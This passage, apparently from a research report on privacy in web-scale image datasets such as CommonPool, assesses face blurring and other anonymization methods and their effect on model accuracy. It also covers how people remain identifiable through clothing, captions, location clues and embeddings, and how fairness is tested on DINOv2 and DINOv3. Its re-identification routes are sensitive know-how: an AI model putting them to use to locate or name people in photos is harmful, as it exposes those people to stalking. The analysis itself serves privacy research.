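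Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested blurring more directly in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*. They used face-recognition software to match obfuscated faces from street recordings to the originals. With a light blur, whose width was 4% of the face image's side length, the software found the correct original 50% of the time on one dataset and 57% on another, without the blur being reversed first. With the 30% blur they use in their own tool, it succeeded only about 3% to 4% of the time.

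For a square face, the ImageNet recipe gives a blur strength of roughly 14% of the side, between these two settings. Buettner and colleagues did not test that strength, so it is unclear how many people recognition software could match in pictures blurred this way. Their attacker also had the original photo of every face, which makes matching easier than it would be with a different photo of the same person.

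### What blurring costs in classification

Yang and colleagues made the first thorough study of how hiding faces affects image recognition. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but 17% of the images contain a face. The researchers trained 15 neural networks on the original images, on images with blurred faces, and on images with a grey rectangle over each face. They tested each network on images treated the same way as its training images, and repeated every training run three times.

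On average, blurring faces lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and covering them with grey rectangles lowered it by 0.9. When a network had five guesses and needed only one to be right, the drops were 0.4 and 0.7. The drop was similar, averaging 0.67 points with five guesses, in the more practical case where networks trained on blurred images have to recognise things in ordinary ones.

Accuracy fell much more than average for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. With five guesses, it fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Faces cover between a quarter and a third of the area of these objects in ImageNet, so the blur removes part of the object too. More generally, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in categories where the blur covered less than 1% of the image, and by 4.0 points where it covered 8% or more.

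Some other large changes in accuracy mean little. Accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although few of those pictures contain a human face. The two breeds look almost the same, and networks trained on blurred images predicted "husky" more often. The difference nearly vanished when a correct label anywhere in a network's top five predictions counted.

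Yang and colleagues also trained the networks further on other tasks. Networks pretrained on blurred images did about as well as those pretrained on originals at recognising scenes and detecting objects, including people. They report the same for recognising facial attributes such as a smile or glasses, but the evidence for this is weaker. Pretraining on blurred images gave better results for six of eight networks, but scored 4.8 points lower for one of the others. One network did worse after pretraining on the original images than with no pretraining, so this test was probably too noisy to detect a modest loss of accuracy from blurring.

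Blurring could have a different effect on accuracy in web-scale data, because nobody corrects the face detector's mistakes. Gadre and colleagues therefore trained CLIP models on CommonPool images with and without blurring, using two ways of filtering the data.

| Filter | ImageNet accuracy, original faces | ImageNet accuracy, blurred faces | Average over all tests, original | Average over all tests, blurred |
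|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score above 0.3, English captions | 20.9% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| CLIP score in the top 30% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Gadre and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for the averages, but the first ImageNet result fell by 1.3 points from a low starting level, a relative loss of about 6%. The models were also small and trained at the second smallest of the contest's four scales, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the loss would grow or shrink at a larger scale. Part of the loss may come from the detector's false alarms.

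In a much larger test, Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on MetaCLIP's 2.1 billion image-caption pairs, once with the original faces and once with each method of hiding them. They also trained models for ordinary ImageNet classification, for outlining objects, and for dense pose estimation, which works out which point on the body each pixel shows. The table gives the change in score for each method.

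| Task (score with original faces) | Gaussian blur | Single average colour | DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | Blacking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (75.9) | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| MetaCLIP, ImageNet without labelled examples (64.8) | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| MetaCLIP, traffic signs without labelled examples (35.5) | +3.5 | 0.0 | +1.8 | −2.6 |
| Outlining objects (35.2) | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
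| Dense pose estimation (63.5) | −1.8 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

Hiding faces can hardly make a model better at recognizing traffic signs, so the 3.5-point gain in the traffic-sign row must come mostly from chance differences between training runs. Gaps of a few tenths of a point between methods are therefore not reliable.

In dense pose, blur preserves accuracy best, followed by the two kinds of pixelization and then blacking out. Mahloujifar and colleagues give this as the general ranking, but in classification blur did worst on four of the five tests they report. Given the noise, the safest reading is that all four methods reduce classification accuracy by about the same amount, and by less than one point on ImageNet.

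They also tested the privacy of plain pixelization at three grid sizes, but measured the loss of accuracy only for a single colour. A finer grid may preserve more useful detail, but they did not measure how much.

### Larger losses in pose estimation

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, found a far larger loss of accuracy for pose estimation. They trained models on anonymized images and tested them on the originals. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photos, the models had to locate 17 points on each body, such as the nose, elbows and knees. On Cityscapes and BDD100K, two datasets of street scenes taken from cars, they had to outline objects, and the table gives the scores for people. All scores are average precision out of 100.

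| Training images | COCO, body points | Cityscapes, people | BDD100K, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Blurred faces | 53.5 | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Grey rectangles over faces | 52.0 | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| Synthetic faces | 60.6 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Blurred bodies | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic bodies | 15.6 | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces lowered the COCO score by 11.7 points but barely affected scores on the street-scene datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. People in COCO tend to be large in the picture and to face the camera. The face detector found a face for 64% of them, compared with 25% in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K. The effect on a dataset of selfies and family photos would presumably be closer to the effect on COCO.

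On COCO, the model became worse at finding whole people as well as points on the face. Hukkelås and Lindseth suggest that it learned to treat the blur or the grey rectangle as a sign of a person, and so missed people in the test photos, which had neither. If so, any artificial-looking patch could cause the same problem, however well it protects privacy.

It is unclear why this loss is so much larger than the 1.8 points in *Privacy Blur*, which also used COCO. The tasks differ, and Hukkelås and Lindseth applied the same blur radius to every face, with hard edges. Hard edges can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used them when covering the face completely, yet the loss was 13.2 points in one and 2.5 in the other. Mahloujifar and colleagues may also have tested their pose models on altered images, which would remove the mismatch between training and testing. They specify unaltered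 test images for the CLIP experiment but not for pose.

Other studies often use the same pictures. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reviews further comparisons of blurring, pixelization and synthetic faces, and those with a named dataset use COCO or Cityscapes. Much less research has examined how hiding faces affects pose estimation on a random sample of web images.

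### Image generation

Blurring faces in training data can harm an image generator more than a classifier, because the generator has to draw the faces. Berrada, Verbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis*, measured the effect on OASIS, a model that turns a map of labelled areas, such as "sky" or "person", into a picture. They trained it on images with blurred faces and compared its results with published ones for the same model trained without blurring.

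One measure was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic results. Another was mean intersection over union, which shows how well the generated objects fitted the areas on the map.

| Dataset | FID, original faces | FID, blurred faces | Fit to the map, original | Fit to the map, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | 17.0 | 18.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
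| ADE-20K | 28.3 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Cityscapes | 47.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

The fit to the map fell by 5 points on COCO-Stuff and almost 4 on ADE-20K, several times the typical loss in classification. Again, Cityscapes was hardly affected. Some of the difference may come from retraining, since Berrada and colleagues did not themselves train the models on unblurred images. They also calculated FID for the blurred version against blurred real images, so a generator would not be penalized for drawing realistically blurred faces. For someone who wants clear faces, blurring probably reduces image quality more than the FID scores indicate.

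Gadre and colleagues warned of this problem when they released CommonPool, saying they had chosen blurring with tasks such as classification in mind and that it might do more harm to models that need to produce faces. OASIS is not a text-to-image generator, so its results are only a rough guide to the effect of training a model like Stable Diffusion entirely on blurred people.

### Replacing faces with synthetic ones

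Synthetic replacement swaps the original face for a generated one that belongs to nobody. This avoids the grey or blurry patches that may mislead a model in training, and in the COCO test it reduced the loss from 11.7 points to 4.6. Hukkelås and Lindseth used their own tool for the replacement. *DeepPrivacy2* (2022) describes the tool and reports a similar pattern. Pixelization harmed pose training on COCO much more than synthetic people did, and the gap between the two methods was smaller on Cityscapes.

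How well a synthetic face protects privacy depends on what the generator receives. DeepPrivacy2 cuts out the face and fills the hole using only the surrounding picture, so the new face can't preserve details of the old one. But the new face may look in a different direction, which puts the eyes and nose in the wrong places for a model learning pose.

Other tools transform the original face instead. They can keep its expression and angle, but they may also keep part of the person's identity. *Beyond Inference Intervention* (2025) explains that diffusion models usually learn identity and other features together, so forcing a change in identity often distorts the expression or other useful details. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) presents a method designed to let software restore the original face later. Its altered faces look convincing and score low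 on similarity to the originals, so the original face may be recoverable even when the altered one looks like a different person.

Buettner and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. Their tool, FM-Anonymize, estimates the position of a person's head in three dimensions, blurs the head, and then uses a diffusion model to generate a new one at the same angle. The model starts from the strongly blurred head, so it gets the lighting and colours but few details of the original face.

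To measure how useful the altered pictures were, they ran an existing pose model on them and compared its output with its output on the originals. Agreement rose from 54.1 with blurring to 79.6 with synthetic heads on their own recordings, and from 39.9 to 68.3 on a public driving dataset. Synthetic heads therefore preserve much more of the information the pose model uses, but this comparison does not measure how a model would perform after training on them, and the original output that served as the standard could itself be wrong.

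The gain came with a small loss of privacy. Face-recognition software matched about 6% of the synthetic heads to the right original, compared with 3% to 4% of the blurred ones. An older diffusion method left most faces matchable, which is a good reason to test each tool separately.

*Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) applies the idea to whole images. A model that can interpret pictures looks for private content, including name badges and documents, and describes the scene without it. A language model then writes editing instructions, and a diffusion model redraws the private parts. Classifiers trained on the edited images came within about 0.5 points of the accuracy of those trained on the originals for objects, but were 4.6 points behind for indoor scenes. The abstract calls accuracy "comparable", which fits the object result better than the indoor-scene result.

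Redrawing people can also change the apparent demographics of a dataset. Dinh and Jin treat a more even mix of apparent races as a sign of better privacy, but the edited images would mislead anyone studying the original mix. Hukkelås and Lindseth describe matching the original demographics as an unsolved problem.

Cost is the main obstacle at web scale. FM-Anonymize needs about four seconds per picture to generate new heads on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, in addition to three seconds for finding and blurring them. CommonPool's detector marked faces in about a quarter of the images, or 3.2 billion in the full pool. At four seconds each, generating the new heads would take

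3.2 billion × 4 seconds ≈ 3.6 million hours

on one such card, more than 80 times the processor-hours of DataComp's largest training run. Faster generators would reduce the cost, but blurring a rectangle will remain far cheaper. Replacing bodies as well is not yet a good option for training, judging by the COCO score of 15.6 for synthetic bodies.

### Which method suits which use

For classification and CLIP-style training, filling each face with its average colour is the method best supported by the measurements. In the tests by Mahloujifar and colleagues, it reduced accuracy no more than blurring did and left almost no facial detail to recover. It still reveals a rough skin tone, mixed with the effect of the lighting. Blacking out the face would remove that too, with a similar effect on accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues recommend pixelization and DP-Pix with suitable settings, but a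 4 × 4 grid is hard to justify because a classifier could still identify about half of the house-number digits obscured by it. The main advantage of Gaussian blur is that it looks better, which matters for pictures people will view but not for most training sets. If a dataset builder does want a blur, the matching tests support a much stronger one than the ImageNet recipe.

For pose estimation, synthetic heads are the best choice if the dataset is small enough to make them practical and the builder has tested how often recognition software can match them. In street scenes where faces are tiny, a plain rectangle works almost as well. For image generation, synthetic faces are the most plausible option because the model would at least learn from something that looks like a face, but the experiments described here did not include training a generator on them.

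CommonPool's builders could cover faces with a single colour instead of blurring them by changing a few lines of the download script. That would protect people better in copies downloaded after the change, and models trained on those copies would have less of each face to memorize. Like every method that changes only the face, it would leave clothes, surroundings and captions unchanged.

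## What still identifies a person after the face is blurred

Even if software found and irreversibly covered every face in a dataset, the pictures would still show bodies, clothes, friends, shop signs and front gardens, and the captions and file data would be unchanged. Gadre and colleagues, who built CommonPool, write in its documentation that it may still be possible to identify people after blurring, for example from names in captions or the distinctive clothing of some athletes and celebrities.

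### A blurred footballer

In an invented example, a photo captioned "Cup final, 4 May 2019" shows a woman with a blurred face. She is wearing a green shirt with the number 14 and the badge of Northmere Rovers, a small-town football club. The badge narrows the candidates to a squad of perhaps 25, the number narrows them to one, and the club's team page gives her name.

If a player's face is blurred and another player's arm hides her shirt number, other clues may still identify her. The club may have posted 40 more photos of the match, in which anyone can look for the same boots, hair and build. If a match report names her team's other ten players on the pitch, she must be the eleventh. If the badge is too small to read, a location tag in the image file can show where the match was played. Many of these clues fit dozens or thousands of people, but she may be the only person who fits them all.

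Mahloujifar and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a player's uniform and number identify them even though the face is missing. They excluded such inferences from their study of blurring and pixelization, so their results show only how well each method hides a face. Either method may be much less effective at hiding the person's identity.

### Names, signs and file data

A caption can identify a person without a search. Hong and colleagues found 139 pictures in which a face was captioned with a full name and a sensitive trait such as religion. Those captions would remain even if the script blurred every face.

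Text in a picture can also identify a person. A résumé with a blurred portrait still shows the applicant's name, phone number and address. The builders of small datasets can remove such text by hand, but nobody could do this for 12.8 billion pictures. *According to Me* (2026) describes the process for a collection of personal photos, videos and emails. A model first screened out sensitive images, and software blurred the faces in the rest. People then reviewed every image and video frame, blurred any faces the software had missed, and covered names on conference badges, ticket numbers, barcodes, receipts and computer screens in the background.

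Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tried to automate the anonymization of street photos. Their software first redrew the people it found and blurred number plates. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, then searched for anything else that might identify someone. In 1,525 photos it marked 1,107 more items, including 635 markings on vehicles, 418 signs and other text, and 37 miscellaneous items, such as windows showing the inside of a room.

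Nobody checked how many of the 1,107 could identify a person. The system covered only 26% of the hand-marked private areas in a separate set of photos, compared with 78% for a model that researchers had trained for the task.

Blurring changes only pixels, so it doesn't remove Exif tags either. These can include the coordinates where the photo was taken and the name of the camera's owner.

### Recognising people by body and clothing

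*Faceless Person Recognition: Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of whether software can recognise people whose heads are hidden. The researchers used about 40,000 photos from Flickr albums, with labels for some 2,000 people. The system learned from about ten labelled photos of each person in the test, then had to name that person in other photos. It used the head, the body and the surrounding scene, and compared the people within each album. The researchers covered the whole head, which hides more than a box around the face does.

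| Heads in the photos | Correctly named, same event (%) | Correctly named, different days (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 86.4 | 51.1 |
| All blurred | 79.2 | 36.0 |
| All blacked out | 71.3 | 23.9 |
| Always guessing the most common person | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Blacked-out heads come closest to a fully hidden face. The system still identified 71.3% of people at the same event, where clothes and surroundings hardly change. On different days it identified 23.9%, about 12 times as many as the simple guess. It did better on blurred heads partly because the team had trained it on them, so it could use whatever detail the blur left.

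Hiding a person's head in one photo is less effective if their face is visible in others. In the different-days test, the system identified 19.6% of people when it used only a photo with the head blacked out, and 35.0% when it could also compare that photo with others from the same album in which faces were visible.

The system chose among 581 people in the same-event test and 199 in the different-days test, using labelled photos of each person. A picture in CommonPool could show almost anyone, and accuracy would fall as the list of candidates grew. But Oh and colleagues used no captions, dates or locations, so they call their results a lower bound on the loss of privacy.

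Ten years later, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, tested newer recognition models on video. They used DeepPrivacy2 to replace people's faces with synthetic ones, then measured how often the models correctly matched people from the first 40% of each original clip to the last 40% of the altered clips. With 50 clips, random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, including for two methods that hide the whole body.

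| Recognition model | Original | Face replaced | Whole body blurred | Whole body greyed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General appearance | 95.0 | 97.5 | 78.7 | 6.1 |
| Appearance, trained to ignore clothing | 96.2 | 95.2 | 85.1 | 8.9 |
| Face | 98.4 | 22.4 | 68.2 | 4.1 |
| Way of walking | 83.0 | 76.6 | 61.7 | 21.3 |

Replacing the face stopped most face recognition but made no real difference to matching by appearance, where the rise from 95.0% to 97.5% amounts to about one clip. Even blurring the whole body left most people recognisable, presumably because the colours of their clothes were still visible.

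The people in each clip wore the same clothes throughout, so the test can't show whether the second model recognised their bodies or their outfits. The background may also have helped. On harder footage from camera glasses in a Vienna museum, the general appearance model matched only 29.4% of the original clips correctly, and the same share after face replacement.

These results apply mainly to an attacker who has another picture of the person from the same occasion. For Northmere's number 14, that could be any of the 40 match photos on the club's website. The experiment doesn't show whether software could link her to a holiday photo from another year.

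Blurring the whole person can hide identity much better if the blur is strong enough. Aufschläger and colleagues matched surveillance pictures of 700 people and ranked the right person first 62.4% of the time with the original pictures, but only 9.4% of the time after blurring. Their blur was probably stronger, relative to the size of the person, than the one in the video test. It also destroyed much more of the picture than blurring only the face would.

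Even without blurring, the body sometimes identifies a person better than the face does. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compares the two on pictures of people in modest clothing, some with partly covered faces. A model that used the whole body did better than face recognition and slightly better than a combination of both.

Software can even learn to recognise people without anyone intending it. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) examines models for finding a particular object in a collection of images. Given only a cut-out of someone's upper clothing, a model trained on subjects other than people reached a mean average precision of 25.6%, a score that rises when more of the true matches appear near the top of the search results. Additional training designed to prevent person recognition reduced the score to 3.0%. The developer of a search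 tool decides whether to add that training, and the builder of an image dataset has no control over that decision.

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes how friends and relatives recognise someone from hairstyle, clothing, build and social setting, together with a rough impression of the face. The paper presents this as an advantage, because its method is meant to defeat face recognition software while letting friends recognise the person in a shared photo. But it is a serious weakness for someone in a training set who wants to hide from a former partner.

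### Working out the place

A photo's background can show where someone lives or works. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like the ones people post on social media.

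Aufschläger and colleagues summarise stronger results for OpenAI's o3 model on DoxBench, a test that uses people's own photos. The model identified the correct metropolitan area 99% of the time, using clues such as street layout and architectural style, and its median error was 5.46 km. On a subset of photos of people at private homes, where o3 could also search the web and zoom in, the median error was 1.09 km.

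An error of this size is too large to identify a house. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 5.46 km covers about 94 square kilometres and contains about 470,000 people. A circle with a radius of 1.09 km contains about 19,000. A first name, a job or a distinctive front door could then narrow the search to one household. o3 dates from 2025, so newer models are probably more accurate.

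Models guess a photo's location more accurately when they are given extra information. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 located privacy-sensitive photos much more accurately than non-experts did, and that an attacker could improve its accuracy by supplying contextual clues. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, gave models Korean street views alone, with a functional caption, or with a caption that revealed more. The revealing captions raised accuracy substantially, and the type of input mattered more than model size. CommonPool users likewise get each picture together with its caption. The models in the study also tended to guess major cities, so people in small towns may be somewhat harder to locate.

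Standard tests may have made general-purpose models look less capable at locating photos than they are. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that in most location benchmarks, 56% to 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. A specialised system could therefore score well partly by recognising the photographer. When the researchers removed this overlap from two benchmarks, two general vision-language models rose to first and second place, so an attacker may not need a specialised tool.

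Vision-language models can also infer people's private attributes from images that show no people. Aufschläger and colleagues cite a study in which models did this with up to 76.4% accuracy. They also cite work by Lermen and colleagues on linking scattered details to a name, in which language-model agents searched for the LinkedIn profiles of pseudonymous users on the forum Hacker News. The agents found up to 55% of the profiles, and 90% of their matches were correct. That experiment used only text, and forum users write far more about themselves than a typical caption contains. But such an agent could also search using details like a caption, a sign and a likely location.

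### Links, settings and boxes

An attacker may also be able to get the unblurred picture, because CommonPool's table links to the originals and blurring is optional. Removing the option to skip blurring from the download script would make little difference, because users could edit the code or download the images with another program.

Dataset builders who distribute image files can enforce blurring by releasing only blurred copies. The public version of the modest-clothing dataset, for example, has blurred faces. CommonPool distributes only links to images, so its builders can't enforce blurring.

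The published bounding boxes also serve as an index of faces. A user can select rows with exactly one large face and a caption that looks like a person's name, then download only those pictures. Without the boxes, the user would have to download the whole pool and run a face detector on it. That would be expensive, though possible for a company, so the boxes mainly help people with less money and computing power. The builders could have left the boxes out and had the script detect faces during each download. This would have required more computation from every user, but the table would not have shown where the faces were.

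Links also stop working. Hong and colleagues encountered a 21.4% failure rate in April 2025. At that rate, about 2.7 billion pictures in the full pool would be unavailable through the script, but their captions, links and face boxes remain in the public table.

A picture may still be available after its download fails. Broken or dead links caused 35.4% of the failures, but in another 19.0% the website refused access. Some of the refused images still opened normally in a browser, probably because the site blocked the download script as a crawler. The Internet Archive also had records for 21.3% of a random sample of 1,000 failed links, so copies of some deleted pictures may survive there.

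An image's CLIP embedding remains even if every copy of the image is gone. The builders computed the embeddings from the unblurred images, so they may contain some information about the face. Someone with another photo of a person could compute its embedding and look for similar entries, including ones whose images no longer exist. Nobody appears to have measured how often this would find the right person. CLIP embeddings represent the whole scene, so the best matches might be people in similar clothes.

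Link decay protects people from new users of the dataset, but it also hides evidence from auditors. The missing images had slightly more detected faces on average than those that downloaded, and failure rates were slightly higher for images whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or Social Security numbers.

### What blurring still achieves

The builders' case for face blurring rests on reducing casual exposure and limiting what models can learn, not on making people anonymous. A researcher scrolling through a downloaded copy sees fewer strangers' faces. Gadre and colleagues write that they do not expect image generators trained on CommonPool to produce recognisable faces, because the script blurs the faces it detects.

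The first argument is sound when the viewer is a stranger. A face is unusually useful for identification because it stays much the same when a person changes clothes or moves to another city. Most other clues become weaker over time. In tests by Oh and colleagues, blacking out heads lowered recognition accuracy by about a sixth when the photos came from the same event, but by more than half when they came from different days. For a private person in a plain coat, with no name in the caption and no readable sign nearby, hiding the face probably removes the easiest way for a stranger to identify them.

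Face blurring offers less protection from people who know the subject. *Pixelation is NOT Done in Videos Yet* (2019) describes experiments in which viewers watched short television clips of famous people with blurred or pixelated faces and still recognised some of them. It also cites a study of photos on social networks, which found that blurring may help when the viewer doesn't know the person but gives no privacy when they do.

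The argument about models holds only for faces that the detector found, in copies whose users left blurring on. Outsiders usually can't check which setting a developer used, and the detector missed faces in more than 100 million images. Even with perfect blurring, a model would learn from the rest of the picture and its caption. If a training set contained many captioned photos of Northmere's number 14, a generator could learn to draw a green shirt and the right hairstyle when someone typed her name. It would have to invent the face, which viewers might take for hers.

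Hong and colleagues left re-identifying blurred people to later research. Nobody has yet taken a random sample of CommonPool's blurred pictures and counted how many people in them an investigator could name.

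## How fairness is tested in models trained on these datasets

A fairness evaluation runs a model on pictures from different groups of people, countries or income levels and compares the scores. Because it tests the finished model, it can reveal problems that nobody noticed in the training data. Meta ran two such tests on DINOv2 in 2023, one using Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects, and the other using Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of people's faces.

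### How the Dollar Street test works

Gapminder, a Swedish educational foundation, created Dollar Street to show how people live on different incomes. Each photo is labeled with its subject, such as "toothbrush" or "roof", the country, and the household's monthly income. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), this "income" is the household's annual consumption, adjusted for household size and converted to a monthly figure. In the full collection of 38,479 images from 63 countries, the monthly figure ranges from about $27 to $19,671.

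Meta's researchers follow a procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022). It uses a smaller version of Dollar Street, with 16,073 images from 289 homes in 54 countries. Goyal and colleagues matched its labels by hand to 94 ImageNet categories. A model like DINOv2 produces embeddings instead of labels, so the tester first trains it to recognise those categories from ImageNet photos, without any Dollar Street pictures.

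The model makes five guesses for each photo, and the tester counts the model as correct if any guess matches the photo's label. Some photos appear several times under different labels, so the tester merges the copies and accepts any of their labels.

Finally, the tester calculates the accuracy for each home and averages those figures within each group, so that a home with many similar photos doesn't dominate the result. If a model gets 90 of 100 pictures right in one home and 12 of 20 in another, pooling the pictures gives 85%, while averaging the two homes gives 75%.

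The groups are four world regions and three income levels. Low-income homes have $27 to $90 a month, medium ones $93 to $1,700, and high-income ones $1,700 to $10,000. The middle group contains 177 of the 289 homes and combines families living on $100 a month with families living on $1,600.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3 on Dollar Street

Oquab and colleagues compared DINOv2 with SEER, an earlier Meta model trained on uncurated Instagram images. Two years later, *DINOv3* repeated the test for the next model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

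| Group | SEER (2022) | DINOv2 (2023) | DINOv3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Medium income | 78.5 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| High income | 86.6 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Africa | 65.9 | 74.0 | 76.7 |
| Asia | 76.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Americas | 81.1 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Europe | 85.6 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Gap between high and low income (points) | 26.9 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Gap between Europe and Africa (points) | 19.7 | 15.7 | 14.0 |

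The text of the DINOv2 paper reports gaps of 25.7% between Europe and Africa and 31.7% between high and low incomes, but its table does not support either figure. The table shows differences of 15.7 and 23.1 percentage points, which are relative drops of 17.5% and 25.5%. The peer-reviewed version still contains the error. *DINOv3* gives DINOv2's gap between the regions as "more than 17%", which fits the table if it means the relative drop.

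All three models do much worse in low-income homes, but whether the disparity is shrinking depends on the measure. Mistakes have become rarer for everyone, and the gap in points has narrowed with each model. But SEER made 3.0 times as many mistakes in low-income homes as in high-income ones, DINOv2 made 3.4 times as many, and DINOv3 made 3.3 times as many. Oquab and colleagues call DINOv2 "slightly fairer" than SEER, which is true of the gap in points but not of the ratio.

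*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), which introduced this version of SEER, reports that SEER's advantage over conventionally trained models was smallest for high-income homes and for Europe and the Americas. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because there is less room to improve on a model that already gets 85% right.

The regional gap may be largely an income gap. Of the 63 African homes in the test, 37 have low incomes and only three have high ones. None of the 34 European homes has a low income, and half have high ones. If DINOv2's accuracy depended only on the income group, its regional scores would be

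Africa: (37 × 67.4 + 23 × 83.3 + 3 × 90.5) / 63 ≈ 74.3%

Europe: (17 × 83.3 + 17 × 90.5) / 34 = 86.9%

That would be a gap of 12.6 points, or four fifths of the real one. However, 37 of the 62 low-income homes are in Africa, so location may partly explain the low-income score. With no low-income European homes to compare, the test can't separate the effect of income from that of location.

The choice of test also affects the size of the gap. Gadre and colleagues tested their CLIP models trained on CommonPool against both Dollar Street and GeoDE, a set of object photos that represents six world regions equally. The gap between the worst-served group and the rest was smaller on GeoDE. Accuracy on GeoDE improved in every region with larger models and more training data, and it approached that of a model trained on GeoDE itself. On Dollar Street, their models had a smaller gap than a standard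 ImageNet model but did worse than a model trained on Dollar Street.

### Different objects or different photographs

A model may score low on photos from poor homes because its training data included no homemade dish brushes, for example, or because the photo of the brush is too dark. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such causes in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. They asked annotators to compare about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and mark how each image differed. The annotators chose from 16 factors, such as shape, texture, pose, background and lighting, and marked an average of 3.2 per image.

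The researchers then checked which factors were more common among a model's mistakes than among all the images:

error ratio = (share of mistakes with the factor − share of all images with the factor) / share of all images with the factor

If 10% of all images are dark but 30% of the misclassified ones are, the error ratio for darkness is 2. A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among misclassified images as among all images.

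Texture, darker lighting and partly hidden objects were most strongly linked to the models' lower accuracy in poor homes. Texture is mostly a property of the object, such as a roof made of thatch instead of tiles, while lighting and obstruction are properties of the photograph. Results on Dollar Street therefore reflect differences in both the objects and the photographs. Annotators marked an unusual texture in 10.2% of images from low-income homes, compared with 2.0% from high-income ones. Roofs, ceilings and floors varied most with income, while pens and phones looked much the same everywhere. The drop in accuracy from high-income to low-income homes was three times as large for the quarter of object types that varied most as for the quarter that varied least.

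Some evidence suggests that texture causes mistakes rather than merely occurring alongside them. When Gustafson and colleagues tested a model trained to rely less on texture, its accuracy on low-income images with an unusual texture rose by 4.1%, compared with 0.8% overall.

The annotation method makes some of these findings more likely, though. The "typical" pictures were the ones that an ordinary recognition model had identified correctly with the most confidence, so other models could be expected to do worse on images that differ from them.

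Gustafson and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy, and the number of training photos in each ImageNet category had at most a weak one. Training data could still matter, because a category can contain thousands of photos of roofs but hardly any of thatched ones.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The annotators disagreed with the original label for 2,476 images, or 18.1%. The researchers showed these images to 79 people from six countries. People from the region where the photo was taken and people from elsewhere both rejected the label a little under half the time, so regional differences in the meaning of words are not a major problem. However, the rejections suggest that around 9% of all the labels are questionable. DINOv3 gets 90.9% right in high-income homes, so some of its remaining mistakes there may be errors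 in the labels.

A model may give a wrong answer about a photo of a dim kitchen because the lighting is poor or because the objects are unfamiliar. The person who took the photo is badly served either way, but the cause matters more to developers. They might fix a lighting problem by darkening existing training photos, but they need new pictures to teach a model about unfamiliar objects.

### Which labels a model gives to people

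Goyal and colleagues use the Casual Conversations dataset to test whether models give people insulting labels. The full dataset has 45,186 videos of paid participants in five US cities, who gave their own age and gender. Annotators added their skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The test uses a smaller version with 2,982 videos, usually two per person, and one frame from each video. Software crops each frame to the face found by a face detector, with some hair and clothing around it. The detector found no face in 29 videos, so people whose faces are hard to detect may be missing from the test.

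The tester trains a classifier on ImageNet categories and runs it on the cropped faces. Oquab and colleagues used 619 categories for DINOv2. They kept the labels among the top five guesses that had a probability of at least 0.1, then sorted them into four types:

| Type | Examples | How the test treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | face, people | Correct |
| Possibly-Human | beard, makeup, scarf, glasses | Recorded separately |
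| Non-Human | gorilla, rat, snake, swine | Harmful |
| Crime | prison | Harmful |

The score is the percentage of images in each group that received at least one label of a given type. An image can count towards several types. The groups combine gender with lighter skin (types I to III) or darker skin (IV to VI), and a separate comparison uses age. These were DINOv2's results in 2023:

| Type of label | Women, darker skin | Women, lighter skin | Men, darker skin | Men, lighter skin |
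|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 97.3% | 97.7% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| Possibly-Human | 15.8% | 17.2% | 52.2% | 48.1% |
| Non-Human | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Crime | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

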